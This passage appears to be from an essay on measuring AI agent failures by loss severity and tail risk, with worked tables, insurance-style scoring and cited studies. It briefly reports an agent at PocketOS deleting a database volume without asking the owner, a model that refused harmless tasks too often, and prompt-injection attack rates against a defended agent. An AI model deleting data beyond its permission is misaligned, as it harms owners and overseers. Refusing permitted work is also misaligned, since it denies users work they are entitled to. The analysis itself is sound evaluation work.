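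The deletion at PocketOS wasn't dominated either, because if the volume had held only test data, deleting it immediately would have saved the owner the minute needed to answer a question. That minute was worth very little compared with the risk to the company's records, so deleting the volume without asking was clearly worse ex ante. The operator's decision to leave a powerful token in a readable file needs its own entry, under the same incident number so that nobody counts the loss twice.

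The database case also shows why an evaluation should record both the likely loss and the actual loss. The agent risked destroying the records permanently, but the owner got them back. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of hospital infusions, adapts NCC MERP's categories for such cases. It rates an error by how likely it was to harm the patient if nobody had intercepted it, instead of by the harm that followed. By the same method, the onion contract at Anthropic's shop gets a likely loss of $60 and an actual loss of zero.

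### Why error counts mislead

Suppose two agents each make 100 decisions and get ten wrong. Agent A loses $1 on each mistake. Agent B loses $1 on nine of its mistakes and $5,000 on the other, when it permanently deletes a customer's file.

| What to report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mean loss per decision | $0.10 | $50.09 |
| Worst loss | $1 | $5,000 |
| Mean loss in the worst 5% of decisions | $1 | $1,000.80 |
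| Share of errors that nobody can undo | 0% | 10% |
| 95% interval for the rate of $5,000 errors | 0 to 3.6% | 0.03 to 5.4% |

The error rates and median loss per error are identical, but B lost about 500 times as much money. The irreversible error is one in ten of B's errors but accounts for 99.8% of its losses.

A severity score with only a few grades hides most of this difference. Rabanser and colleagues calculate

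**safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations**

where a task with a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If all the errors above are violations, with the $1 errors low and the $5,000 error high, A scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. B's average severity is 0.325, so it scores 0.9675. The scores are almost the same because the most serious violation can count for only four times as much as the least serious. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. In their customer service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, and an evaluator could record those in dollars without needing a severity grade.

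Language models with the same error rate can differ in this way. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 factual questions on a nine-grade scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but DeepSeek's distribution had a heavier tail of severe errors. With model judges, 31 of the 210 possible pairs had similar error rates but clearly different patterns of severe errors. Wang reports 85 such pairs with human ratings, but that figure is less reliable because people rated only 519 answers, from 15 of the models. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the ranking of the models changed almost completely. Merging grades may help labellers agree, but it can discard the information that distinguishes A from B, which is another reason to record dollars where possible.

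Wang's models only answered questions, but Owiredu-Ashley reports a similar result for an agent based on GPT-4o mini. A defence against malicious instructions reduced the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. Chance could explain such a small increase, but an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have no reason to investigate it.

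Comparing error rates across companies is even less reliable. NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* says that comparing hospitals by their voluntary error reports is "of no value". Hospitals differ in what they count as an error, how they look for errors, how ill their patients are and whether they punish staff who report mistakes. Likewise, a company that checks every refund its agent issues will find more errors than one that waits for complaints. Comparing two agents fairly requires giving them the same tasks and permissions and checking every decision.

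Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of 336 public incident records in which a generative AI agent acted. Leaving out records from the ten websites that supplied the most raised the figure to 40%. Most of the harmless entries are demonstrations and security disclosures by researchers, so neither percentage measures how often deployed agents cause harm.

### How much a test can show about the worst loss

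B's mean loss depends almost entirely on one event. If B's true rate of $5,000 errors is one in 100, another test of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none. B could then look as safe as A. For the same reason, the absence of such errors in A's test is only weak evidence that A is safe. A's result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean an average loss of about $180 per decision.

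The mean loss in the worst 5% of decisions, which insurers call the conditional value at risk, is based on more than one decision. But it can't include a kind of failure that never occurred in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that makes a model fail and appears once in 100 million uses. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would appear about 100 times in ten billion uses.

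One possible solution is to forecast the worst failures from near misses. The evaluator scores how close each test case came to failure, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer cases. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would start with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models. The method can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of case that the test lacks. Wang had a similar problem when predicting severe errors on hard questions from mistakes on easy ones. The predictions gave some idea of which models would do worse but were much too low for 17 of the 21 models.

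Training may make such forecasts more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent in a small grid world with rare traps, using its expected regret as the risk score. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of 14, and the agent also performed better. Nobody has shown that this works for an agent with access to a company's database. Until someone does, evaluators should call the largest loss in a test the "worst observed loss" and add test cases where an error would cause a large loss.

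### Scores that reward caution or luck

If a score counts only harmful actions, such as deleting a database, an agent that refuses every task will rank first. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a milder version of this problem in their synthetic tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score of eight models for picking the right kind of decision, at 0.95. But it scored only 0.28 on a measure of how useful it remained when a harmless task contained visible malicious text, because it refused too often. None of the 15 agent benchmarks they audited treated efficiency as a main result, so asking an unnecessary question often doesn't lower an agent's score.

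The remedy is to include the cost of caution in the loss. Suppose a third agent asks the principal before each of its 100 decisions and avoids every error, but each question takes up $1 of the principal's time. Its loss is $100, which is much less than B's $5,009 but ten times A's $10, whereas an evaluator who counted only errors would rank it first.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices both errors and checks to work out how an insurer could cover an agent. Its program scores each action's risk using how many things the action could affect, how uncertain it is and other factors, then multiplies the result by how irreversible the action is, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The program then uses the value of the customer's assets to convert the run's score into an expected insurance claim. The same command can therefore lead to a small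 expected claim in a test environment and a very large one at a bank. The program calls for a review only when the expected saving is at least as large as the cost of the review.

Such reviews reduced the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% on 1,000 real runs by coding agents. However, the researchers based the dollar losses on their own assumptions, because no insurer has a history of claims for agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but independent estimates would have been stronger evidence. The risk score is also only a rough guide. It is higher for a failed coding run than for a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

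Scores based only on actual losses have the opposite fault, because they reward agents that take risks and get lucky. In the earlier example of permanent deletions, a $1 check removed a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000. Over 100 deletions, an agent that skips the checks has a 90% chance of avoiding any loss, and it then appears $100 better than a careful agent. On average, though, it is $4,900 worse. An ex ante score would deduct $50 for each unchecked deletion, whether or not anything went wrong.

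That judgment depends on the one-in-1,000 estimate, so an evaluator should also report the chance of a permanent loss at which the judgment would change. Here, that chance is one in 50,000.
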